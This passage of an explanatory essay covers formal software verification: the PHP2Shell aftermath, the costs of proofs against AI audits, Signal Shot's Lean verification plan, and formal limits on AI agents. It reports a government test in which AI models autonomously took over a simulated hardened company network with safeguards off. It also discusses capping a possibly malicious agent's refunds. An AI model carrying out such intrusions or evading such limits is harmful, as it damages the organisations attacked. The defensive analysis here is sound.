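The damage seems to have been smaller than many people feared. In late October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no sign of mass attacks, and by December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the security industry had overreacted. The flaws weren't necessarily harmless, since quick updates may be the reason so little happened. But the episode shows that a fast patch can be enough, which weakens the case for paying for proofs.

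The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a more worrying result on 1 December. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. A real company would be harder to attack, because the simulation had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them some extra initial access. But the simulated network was hardened and had no planted weaknesses.

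This result is awkward evidence for verification because it concerns a whole computer system. An attacker who finds one component verified can try the next, and at $168 an attempt can afford to try them all. A company would therefore need proofs for nearly everything exposed to attackers before it could stop worrying about such attacks.

In the earlier example, a developer bore $100,000 of the expected cost of bugs and would not pay $104,000 for a proof. If AI-assisted attacks double the expected cost, the developer's share rises to $200,000 and the proof is worth buying. At the original price of $500,000, the expected cost would have had to rise more than fivefold. As proofs get cheaper, a smaller increase in damage from attacks is therefore enough to make them worth buying.

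But the developer could buy an AI audit instead. Suppose it costs $20,000 and finds enough bugs to remove 90 per cent of the expected loss. Only $20,000 of the developer's doubled loss would then remain, too little to justify paying $104,000 to remove it. The AI models that found the PHP flaws were doing this kind of audit. In the short run, attacks probably create more demand for finding and fixing bugs than for proving their absence. That would change if audits kept missing bugs that attackers then found, because an audit, unlike a proof, can't show that no bugs remain.

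### Signal Shot

Signal is a good place to test whether verification can keep up with a widely used application. Its code is public, its engineers already work with proofs, and its users care about security. In April 2026, Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, announced Signal Shot. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, says the project aims to verify both the Signal protocol and its Rust implementation in Lean, and that Signal protects the messages of more than 100 million people. Bhargavan (2026), in *Software Verification in Lean*, calls it a challenge to the community, so outsiders are expected to do some of the work.

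Researchers had studied the Signal protocol for years before anybody verified much of the code. The founder of Symbolic Software used a computer to analyse a model of it in 2016 (Symbolic Software, 2026). *A formal security analysis of the Signal messaging protocol* (Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and colleagues, 2020) proved several security properties of the protocol's key exchange and found no major flaws in the design.

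Those results concern a mathematical description of the messages that two phones exchange, so they don't rule out mistakes that exist only in the code. In such a description, a phone deletes each key when it has finished with it. If a programmer forgets to write that step, or leaves a second copy in memory, the proof remains valid, but a thief may be able to read old messages from the real phone.

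Signal Shot's plan, set out in slides from the Beneficial AI Foundation, is built around closing this gap:

| Stage | Work |
|---|---|
| 1A | Describe the protocols and the attacker, and prove security properties |
| 1B | Translate Rust functions into Lean and prove them correct |
| 2 | Connect the proofs about protocols with the proofs about functions |
| 3A | Verify how the app manages its sessions |
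| 3B | Verify that the protocols remain secure in combination |

The two halves of the first stage can proceed in parallel, which suits both volunteers and AI agents. The later stages are harder to divide because they are about how the pieces fit together. For example, two protocols can each be secure on their own and still leak information when they share a key.

Google DeepMind has already achieved part of Signal Shot's goal by a different method, proving properties of one exact build of Signal's compiled code. Signal Shot's proofs about Rust source would also rely on the compiler and on the translation into Lean. But they should not need to change when the compiler is updated, and Signal's programmers could read the statements alongside their own code. An app that changes every few weeks probably needs source-level proofs more than proofs about a single build.

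Cryspen described verification of the full codebase as "still some distance away". Google's result has brought it closer, but the most informative test will come after the proofs are finished. If Signal can release updates for a year with every proof still passing, at a cost a non-profit can afford, that will be strong evidence that verified software can keep up with normal development. Failure would be at least as informative, because few organisations have as much expert help.

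### Guarantees for AI systems themselves

No company appears to have released a general-purpose AI model with a formal guarantee about its effects on the world. Leading language models are still far too large for the tools that verify neural networks.

Developers rely on testing, monitoring and human oversight instead. Anthropic's amended prospectus warns investors that its models may improve faster than the company can measure and evaluate them, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). One reason is that data on its pace of progress arrive late, so the company might see a sharp acceleration only after it had happened. Anthropic doesn't expect to be able to safely let Claude build successive models on its own, without meaningful human supervision. These statements concern management and evidence, and are not backed by mathematical proof.

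Existing formal guarantees for AI products concern the software around the model. Amazon sells a service that translates a customer's written rules into logic and checks a chatbot's answers against them. If the rules give extra leave after 12 months' service and the chatbot promises it to someone with 11, a solver can find the contradiction. But a language model first has to translate both the rules and the answer, and a translation error can make the check wrong. An answer can also satisfy every rule and still mislead someone.

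Guarantees about what an AI agent is *allowed* to do are simpler, because they don't depend on understanding its output. Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds through a small verified program that rejects any refund above $100. The guarantee holds even if the agent is malicious, but the specification needs care. An agent could still issue 10,000 refunds of $100 and cost the shop $1 million, so the program should also limit the daily total. A limit of $5,000 caps what the shop can lose to refunds each day, and the shop doesn't need to verify the model's weights to rely on it.

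This type of guarantee also suits how quickly AI changes. Developers replace their leading models every few months, and a proof about one network's weights would be useless for the next. The proof about the refund program doesn't depend on which model requests the refund, so it stays valid when the shop installs a new one. This guarantee is possible because a refund is a number that a program can check. But most of what people worry about from an AI system, such as bad medical advice or help with a weapon, is text, and nobody has a formal test for harmful text.
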